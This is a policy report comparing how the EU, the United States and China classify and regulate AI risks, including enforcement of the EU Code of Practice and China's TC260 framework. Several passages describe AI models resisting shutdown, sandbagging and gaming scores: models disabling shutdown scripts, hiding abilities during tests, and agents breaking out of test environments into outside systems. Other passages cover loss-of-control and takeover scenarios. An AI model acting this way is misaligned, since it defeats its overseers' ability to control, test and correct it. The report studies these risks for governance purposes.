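The developer uses this evidence to estimate the probability and severity of the harm. Samwald and colleagues let the developer express the result as a word such as "moderate", a position on a matrix, or a range of percentages and euros. This is convenient for companies, but the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, will struggle to compare one company's "moderate" with another's 2–4%.

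The developer then has to decide whether the risk is acceptable. It defines measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. The first tier might be finding known flaws, and the second might be planning a complete attack without help. The developer must also leave a safety margin, because tests can underestimate a model's capabilities and attackers can get round safeguards.

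If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must restrict or withhold the model, add safeguards and assess it again. It might sell access only to vetted customers, filter harmful requests or train the model to refuse them. The safeguards must withstand attempts to remove them, and the developer must account for how it releases the model. These requirements would make it hard to justify publishing this model for anyone to download.

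By the time the model goes on sale, the developer sends the AI Office a report with its test results and its reasons for going ahead, but it doesn't need approval first. The developer sets its own thresholds, as in voluntary if-then commitments, so the effectiveness of the rules depends a good deal on whether the AI Office is willing to challenge a poor justification.

After release, the deadline for a first incident report depends on the harm:

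| Harm involving the model | Deadline after the developer learns of the model's involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

A blackout that engineers can repair may not count as irreversible, so the developer might have five days to report the attack. Britain's cyber bill would give the organisations attacked only 24 hours. The developer must also update the AI Office at least every four weeks and send a final report, including an analysis of the cause, within 60 days of resolving the incident.

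This combination of measures has some expert support. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) describes a survey in which 76 experts rated 27 measures. Three stood out: sharing reports of incidents and security problems, independent audits before release, and risk assessments before release. The Code includes versions of all three. However, the survey recorded experts' expectations and did not test whether the measures had reduced harm in practice.

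### A harm outside the four

Suppose the same model rates job applicants lower when their writing contains features of a minority dialect, and hundreds of employers use software built on it. The developer has to consider discrimination when it looks for further risks. But if it concludes that the harm isn't specific to the most advanced capabilities, for instance because older models are just as biased, the Code doesn't require it to write a scenario, estimate the harm or decide whether the harm is acceptable.

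Even if the developer classifies the discrimination as systemic, it has more freedom than with cyber offence, because it can replace the measurable tiers with other criteria if tiers don't suit the risk.

The rules for high-risk uses should help here, because they cover ranking job applicants. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), an analysis by a digital rights group, explains why they may not be enough. The company that sells the recruitment software has to reduce the risks it can reasonably address through its own design. If the bias comes from the underlying model, redesigning the software may not remove it. The model's developer may also have told the software company little about the training data.

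The rules treat the two harms more similarly after an incident. If the model's discrimination broke EU rules that protect fundamental rights, its developer might have to report the incident within 15 days, even though it had never assessed the risk as systemic.

### How discrimination left the mandatory list

Discrimination was on the mandatory list in the first two drafts of the Code:

| Version | Risks that signatories always had to treat as systemic |
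|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyber offence; CBRN; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; large-scale discrimination |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Cyber offence; CBRN; large-scale manipulation; large-scale illegal discrimination; loss of human oversight |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Cyber offence; CBRN; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
| Final version, July 2025 | The same four |

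The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) moved automated AI research, in which models speed up the development of other models, into the entry on human oversight. It also asked companies to consider the "single points of failures" that could arise if many organisations relied on a few models. The examples in the final version mention risks to critical infrastructure but not this kind of dependence, which is one of the main structural risks for an electricity network.

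The third draft caused the sharpest dispute because it moved discrimination, privacy, child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent to a list of risks that companies could choose to consider. *Civil society's urgent warning* (5Rights Foundation, Ada Lovelace Institute and others, 2025) asked the Commission to reverse this. It said that representatives of the institutions that had passed the Act, including members of the European Parliament, shared the signatories' concerns.

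Samwald and colleagues defended the shorter list. They wanted to make compliance as easy as possible and to build on safety frameworks that many companies already used. They also thought other laws dealt better with the risks they had made optional, and that these risks arose more clearly in finished products than in models. They argued that, legally, a systemic risk has to be specific to high-impact capabilities. The campaigners thought the drafters were also under heavy pressure to cut the Code down so that more companies would sign it.

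The campaigners replied that nearly all the company frameworks had left out human rights, so copying them would repeat the omission. CDT found gaps in the other laws too. The Digital Services Act, for example, requires risk assessments only from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and many uses of a model take place outside those services.

CDT pointed out that the Act names fundamental rights in its definition of systemic risk and gives discrimination as an example elsewhere. The drafters still have the better reading of the definition, because it names fundamental rights as something a systemic risk may harm and separately requires the risk to be "specific" to advanced capabilities. But discrimination can sometimes meet that requirement. CDT cites research in which larger models understood African American English better but showed more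 prejudice against its speakers.

The final version was a partial compromise. It kept the four mandatory risks, but companies now also have to search for others, drawing on examples that include discrimination, privacy, abuse images and the environment. According to CDT, the third draft had left out the environment entirely. But companies keep considerable discretion over whether to treat these harms as systemic.

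### The first enforcement cases

The duties on developers began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission has only been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can now investigate, order corrective measures and impose fines, as Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators* describes. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply with the duties.

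The summer's agent incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic quickly became the first test. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said in October that such requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

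On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January. The Commission answered that it had only sent requests and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A company that broke the rules could be fined up to 3% of its yearly sales.

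The companies' best defence may be that the incidents happened during testing. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, notes that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Some lawyers think the Commission therefore has no authority over the tests, but Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still amount to a failure to assess risk during internal research.

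Both sides can find support in the text. The Act's duty to assess systemic risks covers risks from a model's development as well as its sale and use. But the exclusion means that a model a company has never sold may not legally be a general-purpose model. Much could depend on which models escaped. If a company was testing a version of a model already on sale, the Commission's case looks stronger, because Samwald and colleagues generally treat the versions of a model together, including those with few safeguards. If the model was entirely new, the Commission would find it harder to argue that the exclusion doesn't apply.

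The answer matters most for loss of control, because a developer may test a model without its usual safeguards before release, and an agent can escape as easily then as after release. If the exclusion covers all such tests, the EU has made loss of control a mandatory category but left out one of the stages at which it is most likely to begin.

The AI Office also needs enough staff to judge the companies' technical evidence. In July 2025 the drafters urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people and cited Britain's AI Security Institute as a model for recruiting experts.

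### What remains for member states

The EU can fine developers, but recovery from an incident falls mostly to its 27 member states, which run their own emergency services and hospitals. Two EU laws from 2022 set minimum standards. Under the NIS2 Directive, organisations such as energy companies and hospitals must manage their cyber risks and warn the authorities within 24 hours of a significant incident. The Critical Entities Resilience Directive covers other dangers, including natural disasters and sabotage. It requires member states to identify the organisations that provide essential services, and most of those organisations must plan how to withstand and recover from disruptions.

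A country overwhelmed by a disaster can ask for help through the Union Civil Protection Mechanism. The EU coordinates offers from other countries and has a reserve, rescEU, that includes medical supplies and power generators. This works well for a flood in one region, but the generators, like Britain's water tankers, could run short if AI-assisted attacks hit several countries at once.

These arrangements deal mainly with consequences, as British emergency planning does, so they can help whether or not a harm is on the Code's list. But they would work better with some of the information developers now have to produce. Under the Code, a company estimates when its models will reach the next tier of risk. If several developers expected their models to be able to plan attacks on power networks within nine months, energy ministries would know how long they had to replace old controllers and rehearse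 manual restarts. The full reports are confidential, so the AI Office would have to pass on such warnings without revealing company secrets.

Better preparation could eventually change the list of regulated models as well. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that which models count as having systemic risk may change as technology advances and society adapts. A model that could cause blackouts across Europe today might be much less dangerous once most electricity networks can run without their computers. The Commission would need evidence of this ability from member states before relaxing any duties on that basis.

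## United States assessments of infrastructure and catastrophic risk

The EU lists all its mandatory systemic risks in one code, but in the United States several federal bodies classify AI risk for their own purposes. No public US register scores AI risk alongside other national risks, as Britain's does for cyber attacks and floods. The Federal Emergency Management Agency's national preparedness report (FEMA, 2024) covers only domestic emergencies, and refers readers to the intelligence agencies for international threats and to two other documents for domestic ones. *Catalyzing Crisis* (CNAS, 2024), a primer from a national security think tank, warned that "categorical confusion" could make it harder for policymakers to see what is distinctive about AI's dangers.

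### Three categories for critical infrastructure

In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered federal agencies to assess, within 90 days and then every year, how AI could endanger critical infrastructure such as electricity and water. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and its cybersecurity agency, CISA, gave them a template with three categories. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, set them out in *DHS Needs to Improve Risk Assessment Guidance for Critical Infrastructure Sectors* (2024):

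- **Attacks using AI:** somebody uses AI to plan, automate or enlarge a physical or cyber attack, for example by tricking staff into revealing sensitive information.
- **Attacks on AI systems:** somebody manipulates an AI system that the infrastructure relies on.
- **Failures in design and implementation:** the AI malfunctions or does something unintended because people planned, built or ran it badly.

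Attacks using AI and attacks on AI systems are both misuse, but separating them is useful because they affect different organisations. A water company that uses no AI can still suffer an attack planned with AI, but it has no AI training data for an attacker to corrupt. Failures in design and implementation are accidents. None of the categories covers structural harm, so an electricity company whose staff were forgetting how to restart the grid by hand would have no obvious place to record that loss of skill.

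DHS used the same categories in its April 2024 guidelines for critical infrastructure owners and operators, which Hogan Lovells' *DHS issues AI security and safety guidelines for critical infrastructure* summarises. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that DHS released an analysis of AI and weapons of mass destruction on the same day. Even within DHS, officials classified risks according to what they were trying to protect.

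### Seventeen assessments and one estimate of likelihood

Nine agencies assessed 16 sectors and one subsector, election infrastructure. GAO then checked whether the 17 assessments contained what an official would need to choose measures:

| What GAO looked for | What it found |
|---|---|
| Uses of AI in the sector | Complete in all 17 |
| Potential risks | Partial in 16, missing in 1 |
| Level of risk, combining likelihood and impact | Complete in none |
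| Measures to reduce risk | Complete in 16, missing in 1 |
| Links between measures and risks | Partial in 7, missing in 10 |

Only one assessment gave the likelihood of the risks it described. Most agencies therefore had lists of risks and measures, but no way to tell which measure mattered most. They told GAO that 90 days was too short for the assessments and that there was little data on such a fast-changing technology. The DHS template was also at fault because it did not include likelihood or links between measures and risks.

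The measures themselves were sensible. An official could match some of them to the three categories roughly like this:

| Category | Measures from the agencies' assessments |
|---|---|
| Attacks using AI | Staff training; plans for responding to incidents |
| Attacks on AI systems | Tracking the sources of a model's data; a kill switch for a compromised system |
| Failures in design and implementation | Testing before use; people who monitor automated processes |

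Backup systems belong in all three rows because they help whatever the cause of a failure, just as rehearsing a grid restart helps with every kind of blackout. Most of the agencies did not link measures to risks, a step that could have helped them find such overlaps.

### What remains in force

President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, days before the second round of sector assessments was due. The revocation ended the yearly duty to assess AI. A 2021 law still requires the lead agencies to assess risks to their sectors, and they may choose to include AI.

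DHS had agreed with GAO's criticism and promised better guidance by the end of March 2025, but the new administration began a policy review and, while it was under way, paused the memorandum that set out how agencies protect infrastructure. In February 2026 GAO still listed its recommendation as open, and DHS expected to finish the work by 31 March 2027, more than two years after GAO asked it to act quickly.

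The categories have lasted better in technical advice. CISA's 2025 principles for industrial systems cover accidents such as inaccurate forecasts, and the August 2026 warning about Siemens controllers described attacks using AI. A company can use this advice to protect its own plant, but it does not show the government which sectors are least prepared, as the yearly assessments were meant to.

### Comparing AI with asteroids and nuclear war

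Congress had asked for a much broader comparison in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022. The U.S. Code defines a global catastrophic risk as one that could significantly harm or set back civilisation worldwide, and an existential risk as one that could end in human extinction. The Act required DHS and FEMA to assess both, with expert estimates for the next 30 years. The Act mentions "emerging technologies" without naming AI, but *Senate Report 117-254* gave the abuse of AI as an example of an emerging catastrophic risk.

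DHS and FEMA commissioned the research organisation RAND. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, compared six hazards:

| Hazard | Likelihood | Expected change in risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Deeply uncertain | Increase of unknown size |
| Asteroid or comet | Global devastation about once in 10 million years | None, or a decrease |
| Supervolcano | Largest class of eruption about once in 15,000 years | None |
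| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% | Increase |
| Severe climate change | Under 1% for warming of more than 4°C | Increase |
| Severe pandemic | No overall figure | Increase |

Analysts can use the geological record to answer Congress's question for volcanoes. A rate of one eruption in 15,000 years means about a 0.2% chance of an eruption in the next 30 years. For AI, Willis and colleagues had no such record and little rigorous modelling. They call the risk *deeply uncertain*, meaning that analysts don't know, or decision-makers can't agree on, how the main causes interact, what probabilities to use or how to value the outcomes. They mention surveys in which AI researchers typically gave a 2–5% chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome, but treat these estimates as opinions.

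### Why RAND treated AI as an amplifier

Willis and colleagues treat AI mainly as something that makes other dangers worse, because, unlike an asteroid, it "has no inherent kinetic or physical effect". They say it could do this if somebody used it to cause a catastrophe, or if it failed in a way that people couldn't easily detect or correct.

For example, a badly designed AI system could start a nuclear war by wrongly reporting an incoming attack, so that a leader orders retaliation. Willis and colleagues think this is more likely than the system setting off a weapon by itself, which they consider unlikely. In another of their cases, a state strikes first because it trusts its AI too much and believes it can find and destroy all of its enemy's missiles.

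A group could attack an electricity grid by sending customers fake discounts that encourage them to use power at the busiest time. This could disrupt the AI that forecasts demand and lead to widespread outages. Willis and colleagues expect the weaknesses of the affected systems and the links between them to determine whether this kind of disruption becomes a global catastrophe, which is a good argument for making those systems more resilient.

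They were more dismissive of an AI takeover, finding no compelling evidence that one could happen within 30 years and describing the scenarios as "thought exercises". That description fit much of the evidence in 2024, but it is much less accurate now. The 2026 break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents were far from a takeover, but they showed that one early step of the scenario can happen. By March 2026, another RAND team had listed loss of human control alongside cyberattacks and biological weapons when introducing its survey of 24 experts (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026, *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*).

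In their 2024 RAND assessment, Willis and colleagues list response and recovery measures for the five hazards other than AI, such as food stockpiles for nuclear war and faster development of medicines for pandemics. They consider such measures "inapplicable" to AI because there are too many undefined ways in which it could cause a catastrophe. This is their most questionable judgement, because if AI mostly amplifies the risks of pandemics and nuclear war, the measures for those hazards would also help when AI is part of the cause. The judgement makes sense only for catastrophes unique to AI, about which planners know very little.

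### A response plan without a deadline

The U.S. Code requires DHS to add a strategy for catastrophic incidents to each of the federal government's interagency emergency plans. Each strategy must explain how the government would meet people's basic needs, work with state governments and charities, and obtain help from allies. Planners must assume that several kinds of infrastructure have failed, that state and local governments barely function, and that the armed forces are too busy to help. Congress did not require planners to know the cause of the catastrophe, and these assumptions would fit a severe AI-assisted attack on power and communications about as well as a nuclear war.

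FEMA must then lead an exercise within a year of the strategy being added to the plans, and DHS must report to Congress within a year of the exercise. DHS must also recommend any further powers that agencies need. But the Act sets no deadline for the strategy, so if nobody writes it, the deadlines for the exercise and the report never start.

No strategy, exercise or report under these provisions appears to be public. DHS may have done this work privately, but a state emergency manager can't plan around a strategy that isn't available, and outsiders can't check whether it would work.

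The Act remains law, but it requires a new assessment only every ten years. The first was due in December 2023, so the next is due in December 2033. That interval is reasonable for volcanoes, but the government would need to update the assessment much sooner for AI.

### The 2026 threat assessment

The US intelligence agencies publish a threat assessment every year. *ODNI Releases 2026 Threat Assessment* (Wang, 2026) lists the three parts of the March 2026 edition: the homeland, technological challenges and diverse threat vectors. This edition is the first with a separate section on technology, according to *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment* (Kozlowskyj, 2026).

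The agencies treat AI as a source of national power and as something that strengthens other threats. They name China as the most capable competitor and note that armies have used AI to help choose targets. Gabbard (2026), the director of national intelligence, told senators in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI* that AI would probably accelerate cyber threats and that people must remain in control of machines that might "autonomously violate the interests of the American people". The official account therefore mentions loss of control, but only in a sentence of testimony that gives no scenario or probability.

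In the 2024 edition, the agencies expected governments to use generative AI to repress critics abroad, and officials at that year's hearing discussed AI in election interference. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) found no meaningful mention of election interference, disinformation or the spread of autocracy in the new edition or at its hearing. Kozlowskyj adds that the agencies do not name Volt Typhoon or Salt Typhoon, two Chinese intrusions into American infrastructure.

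Gabbard said that the assessment follows the priorities in the president's National Security Strategy, so a change of headings can reflect a change of policy as well as new intelligence. The omission is therefore poor evidence that the danger had gone away. Britain added democratic interference to its own register four months later, and Defense One quotes a senior EU official who still considered AI-assisted manipulation a serious threat.

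### Testing models and preparing for incidents

*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, recommended that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test the most capable models for national security risks, including help with cyberattacks and with biological or nuclear weapons. It also recommended that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) add AI to the instructions that federal agencies follow after a cyberattack. The plan proposed a centre, led by the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), through which infrastructure companies would share information about AI threats.

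Besides addressing hostile attacks, the plan recommends research on making AI systems easier to understand and control, and regular studies of AI's effect on jobs. But it tells NIST, the federal standards agency, to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from its framework for managing AI risk.

In June 2026 a further executive order called for a voluntary arrangement for the government to examine top models up to 30 days before release. An October analysis in the legal publication Lawfare argued that the result was a licensing system in practice, although the order disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

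The United States thus has influence over developers that Britain lacks, but the public knows little about how officials use it. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release details of the testing framework. Without those details, outsiders cannot tell whether officials test models for loss of control or only for their ability to help with attacks.

The timing also limits what early access can prevent. Early access could give power companies a few weeks to patch their systems before attackers get a new model, if the government warns them. It helps much less with agents that escape while a developer is still testing them, because they can escape before the 30 days begin.

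### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a think tank that Manhattan Project scientists founded in 1945, has proposed a way to examine all these risks together. Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) uses a formula that is common in national security:

Risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

For an attack on the grid, the threat is a group that intends to attack and is able to. The vulnerability might be an unpatched controller, and the consequence is hospitals without power.

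With AI, the three factors can affect one another. FAS notes that weak oversight of a powerful system is a vulnerability that could turn the system into a threat. If better oversight halved both the threat and the vulnerability, the risk would fall to a quarter of its original level, so a policymaker who counted only one of these effects would undervalue oversight.

The formula works less well for structural harm. Staff who forget how to run a grid by hand count as a vulnerability. But if AI gradually replaces most workers, there may be no hostile group or failure to count as a threat. Taken literally, the formula would then put the risk at zero, however many people lose their income. FAS avoids this conclusion by using the formula as a guide to thinking and stressing that risk comes from how AI, institutions and infrastructure interact.

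*Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a briefing for policymakers from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), explains that people disagree about policy measures partly because they expect different things from AI. Some think it is mostly hype, others a powerful but normal technology, and others a step towards systems that may escape human control. FAS suggests asking anyone who proposes a policy what evidence would change their mind, and whether that evidence would arrive in time to matter.

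FAS recommends better testing, model security, careful deployment, help for defenders and resilience, all of which depend on the government having enough expertise. Its resilience measures include crisis response and backup systems, the kind of measure that RAND had set aside for AI. The Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 call to pause the training of more powerful AI, funded the work. This funding may have influenced which risks received attention, but most of the recommendations would be useful even if AI progressed slowly.

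### National security first

The official categories have changed unevenly since January 2025:

| Concern | Before | Since |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks using AI | A DHS category | Prominent in the threat assessment and the plans for model testing |
| Attacks on AI systems | A DHS category | Part of the Action Plan's proposals on incidents |
| Accidents | A DHS category in yearly sector assessments | Voluntary guidance and research |
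| Disinformation | Prominent at the 2024 threat hearing | Missing from the 2026 assessment |
| Unequal treatment | A concern in NIST's framework | White House instruction to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion |

There is a reasonable case for putting national security first. Intelligence agencies know things about foreign attackers and weapons that companies can't find out, so when they test whether an AI model could help someone build a biological weapon, they may find dangers that private testing misses. The harm could also be enormous and irreversible. Regulators and courts that already handle faulty products can deal with many accidents, and experts disagree about how large structural harms are. An agency with few specialists may achieve more by testing for a handful of severe dangers than by assessing every effect of AI on society.

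This argument justifies an order of priority, but not neglecting accidents. The routes to nuclear war that RAND considers more likely include a false alarm from a faulty system, which is an accident with the gravest consequences for national security. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 were also accidents, and analysts looking for hostile governments would not have predicted them. Structural changes can also weaken a country's defences. For example, an enemy can do more damage to a grid that nobody knows how to restart.

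Courts and regulators mostly act after something has gone wrong, and regulators may each miss that several sectors depend on the same AI supplier. The government could identify such shared dependence by building on the 17 sector assessments, which had all listed how their sectors use AI. Adding the supplier, the likelihood of failure and how long each service could run without AI would take far less work than testing a frontier model, and would show the government where an attack or accident would do the most damage.

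## China's framework of AI risks and matching measures

China's main document on AI risk has linked its measures to particular risks since its first version. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) ends with a table that lists each risk beside the measures against it. Auditors found that none of the 17 American sector assessments fully linked its measures to particular risks.

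TC260 is the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards. It works under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main authority over the country's internet, data and AI. TC260 published the framework in September 2024, then replaced it with version 2.0 in September 2025 and version 3.0 in September 2026.

The CAC described the framework as a "technical document" when it announced version 2.0, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. The framework is not a law, but it may still influence companies. In a state television interview reposted in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng said that regulators can use version 3.0 as a yardstick when they supervise a company.

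In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) conclude that China's framework is mainly for a domestic audience, although it comes with an official English translation. The CAC released version 2.0 at a Chinese cybersecurity event rather than at the United Nations meetings a week later, and the first version had already led to new Chinese standards. Alibaba and Huawei were among the companies that contributed to version 2.0.

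### Inherent, application and derivative risks

The current framework has three categories:

| Category | Source of the risk | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent | Weaknesses in models, algorithms, data and computing facilities | Invented answers; poisoned training data; foreign export controls that cut off the supply of chips |
| Application | Mistakes, misuse and failures when people use AI | Automated cyberattacks; agents that exceed their permissions; robots that injure people |
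| Derivative | Wider effects on society and the environment | Less demand for labour; pressure on electricity and water; AI that escapes human control |

Geopolitechs attributes all three categories to version 1.0, but that version had only the first two, and it put several social harms under "ethical risks". TC260 added the derivative category in 2025.

The first two categories, inherent and application risks, do not correspond to accident and misuse. Model theft is deliberate but counts as an inherent risk, while a wrong diagnosis by a medical AI is accidental but counts as an application risk. This division is more useful than accident and misuse for deciding which company should act, because the developer can usually do most about inherent risks and the organisation using the system can do most about application risks. Derivative risks are mostly structural, so no single company can do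 much about them.

In an unusual entry, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) accuses "certain countries" of using technological monopolies and export restrictions to disrupt the global AI supply chain. A hospital that could no longer get replacement chips would have a real problem, but the entry also treats a trade dispute as a safety risk. The measures in version 1.0 included diversifying suppliers and jointly developing chips, which also serve China's industrial policy.

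### Weapons misuse and its measures

Version 1.0 warns that AI could greatly reduce the skill a non-expert needs to design, make, obtain and use nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. The table lists two technical measures against this risk. Companies should limit a service to what its users need and remove features that somebody might abuse. They should also get better at tracing what customers end up using the system for.

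The governance measures are much broader and apply to all application risks. They include grading AI systems by risk, labelling services so that people can trace them, training safety specialists and cooperating with other countries. Under the grading measure, the government would register systems that pass a computing threshold or serve certain sectors, and would require protection throughout their life cycle.

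The developer of a model that helps chemists design drugs might give each laboratory only the functions its research requires and later check how the laboratory used the results. The government would learn that the model existed through the registration system.

The table omits the most direct measure from this row. Elsewhere in version 1.0, TC260 tells developers to keep sensitive data about these weapons out of training, but the table lists that instruction under data risks such as leaks. A developer who looked up only weapons misuse would miss it. Excluding the data may not be enough, because version 2.0 warns that some models can retrieve outside information while they answer, so a model may still find sensitive data that its developer excluded from training.

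Other rows match measures to risks less well. The table in version 1.0 lists only a technical measure against the use of AI in cyberattacks, and this measure protects the model itself from tampering but does nothing for the victim of an attack. For AI failures in energy, finance and transport, the table lists tracing end uses to prevent weapons manufacture. After a framework links a risk to a measure, somebody therefore still has to check that the measure would work.

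### Five levels of risk

Version 2.0 added a method for grading risks. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary from a European standards project, the five levels are low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. The level depends on where people use the AI, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it. Under Version 3.0, which keeps these three factors, the grade should determine the measures.

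An agent that can switch power lines on and off across a province would rate high on all three, while a chatbot that answers questions about bills in one town would rate low. Both grades seem right, and an official could reach them without estimating probabilities, a task the American agencies found difficult.

One weakness of the method is that none of the three factors measures how likely harm is. Scale could also be misleading. A drug-design model with fifty users is a small application, but a single malicious user might be enough to cause a catastrophe, so a regulator who gave scale much weight would grade the model's risk too low.

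Sheehan and Singer find the grading system rather general and "a bit bureaucratic". TC260 expects each sector's regulators to adapt it, so health and energy regulators could define "major" differently. Ten days after version 2.0 came out, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal grading standard, which could prevent some of these differences.

Chinese researchers have proposed more detailed methods. 贾, 张 and colleagues (2026), in *面向安全治理的大语言模型风险分析与应对策略研究*, describe existing schemes for language models as fragmented. They use standard "risk label cards" to analyse real incidents, and score the risks with a version of DREAD, a software security method based on factors such as how much damage an attack would do and how easy it would be.

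### Open models and employment

Chinese companies publish many of the world's leading open-weight models, so the framework's treatment of them matters well beyond China. Version 1.0 encouraged open-source technology as a way to make supply chains more secure. Sheehan and Singer call version 2.0 the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open-source technology. A defect in a published model can spread to every product built on it, and criminals can more easily train "malicious models".

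Version 2.0's technical measure for open models was weak, saying only that the assessment of how flaws spread from them "should be strengthened". Version 3.0 adds that their safeguards can be removed and that nobody can repair the copies. It also criticises closed models, because the company alone designs the safeguards and outsiders struggle to check them.

According to the television interview, version 3.0 also prohibits certain conduct when people download and use open models. Such limits may restrain a Chinese company that wants to stay on good terms with its regulator, but they will do much less to restrain a criminal abroad who already has a copy.

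Version 1.0 said little about employment except that AI would transform "traditional views on employment, fertility, and education". The matching technical measures were emergency controls for AI in important sectors and filters against discrimination, neither of which helps people who have lost their jobs. Version 2.0 is much more direct. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) quotes its warning of "a marked decline in demand for traditional labor" as capital, technology and data become more important. Version 2.0 also covers emotional dependence on AI products and the loss of people's ability to learn and create independently.

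### From a distant danger to reported incidents

Version 1.0 listed loss of control last among the ethical risks. TC260 described a future AI that might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize control from humans. The table's only technical measure for this risk was to equip AI in government, critical infrastructure and other sensitive sectors with emergency controls.

Version 2.0 added preventing loss of control to the framework's principles. Under this principle, people should make the final decision at critical stages, and "circuit breakers and one-click control" should be available in extreme situations. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory called the new emphasis on human control a "major leap" in the logic of governance.

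Version 3.0 of TC260's framework, published a year later, covers incidents that had already occurred. It cites industry reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts after users told them to stop, and of others that hid their abilities when they recognised a test. It also describes models that broke out of test environments and into real outside systems to improve their scores. TC260 names no company, but the last description resembles the incidents at American developers that summer.

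These reports also show a weakness in one-click control. If a model can rewrite the script that shuts it down, the switch has to be somewhere the model cannot reach, such as in the power supply or on a separate network. A developer can do this in its own data centre, but not for a copy running on someone else's computers.

Break-ins by AI agents were hard to place in the International AI Safety Report's categories because they look like both misuse and malfunction. Version 3.0 covers them twice. It classes a model that departs from its expected behaviour as an inherent risk, and an agent that starts a cyberattack while pursuing a legitimate task as an application risk. This overlap is untidy, but it lets developers and network defenders each find the danger under their own heading. Version 3.0 also has an appendix on managing the risks of agents.

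*人工智能风险相关术语研究（二）* (2025), a glossary from Tsinghua University's research centre CISS in Beijing, found no established definition of AI loss of control in Chinese writing. It distinguishes a system that stops following rules or human wishes from people losing the ability to manage it. Emergency planners need this distinction because an engineer may be able to end the first kind of incident, while the second requires a plan for when intervention fails.

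### Emergency plans and manual operation

Version 1.0 of the framework already calls for emergency plans, drills and a system for sharing information about threats. It also calls for companies that provide AI services to report safety incidents promptly to the authorities.

It also advises organisations in critical sectors not to rely completely on AI for decisions, and to be able to switch quickly to people or traditional methods after an accident. For an electricity company, this would mean keeping staff who can restart the grid by hand. Such organisations should also record when staff reject the AI's decisions. If rejections fell towards zero, the AI might have improved or staff might have lost the skill or confidence to disagree, and a manual drill would help to show which.

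China's 2025 national emergency response plan mentions AI safety alongside hazards such as epidemics and cyberattacks. This gives local officials a reason to prepare, but they also need to know what would count as an AI emergency and whom to call. Version 3.0 of the framework proposes a wider system of laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control.

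央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on the website of China's national radio, quotes Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology support centre. Wang said that China still lacked regular professional testing for poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safeguards. Without those tests, an emergency team might not learn of a backdoor until somebody used it. Wang also wanted better coordination where AI risks overlap with data security and the protection of personal information.

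翁 (2025), in *从二阶防控到四阶规避*, asks how China should prepare for an AI "Chernobyl". The proposals include safety thresholds, worst-case scenarios and spare capacity that lets a system tolerate errors. 翁 was a doctoral researcher at the Central Party School, which trains Communist Party officials, so the paper is evidence of debate close to the government, not of government policy.

### Which risks become rules

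Sheehan and Singer compare the framework to NIST's voluntary guidance in the United States, but expect China to turn its version into binding standards much faster. In January 2025, four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft list of the technical standards needed to carry out the framework. By October 2025, standards for labelling AI-generated content were in force.

The State Administration for Market Regulation and SAC's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which sets basic safety requirements for generative AI services, took effect in November 2025. Its translators at Georgetown University doubted whether the authorities could enforce the stricter parts, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

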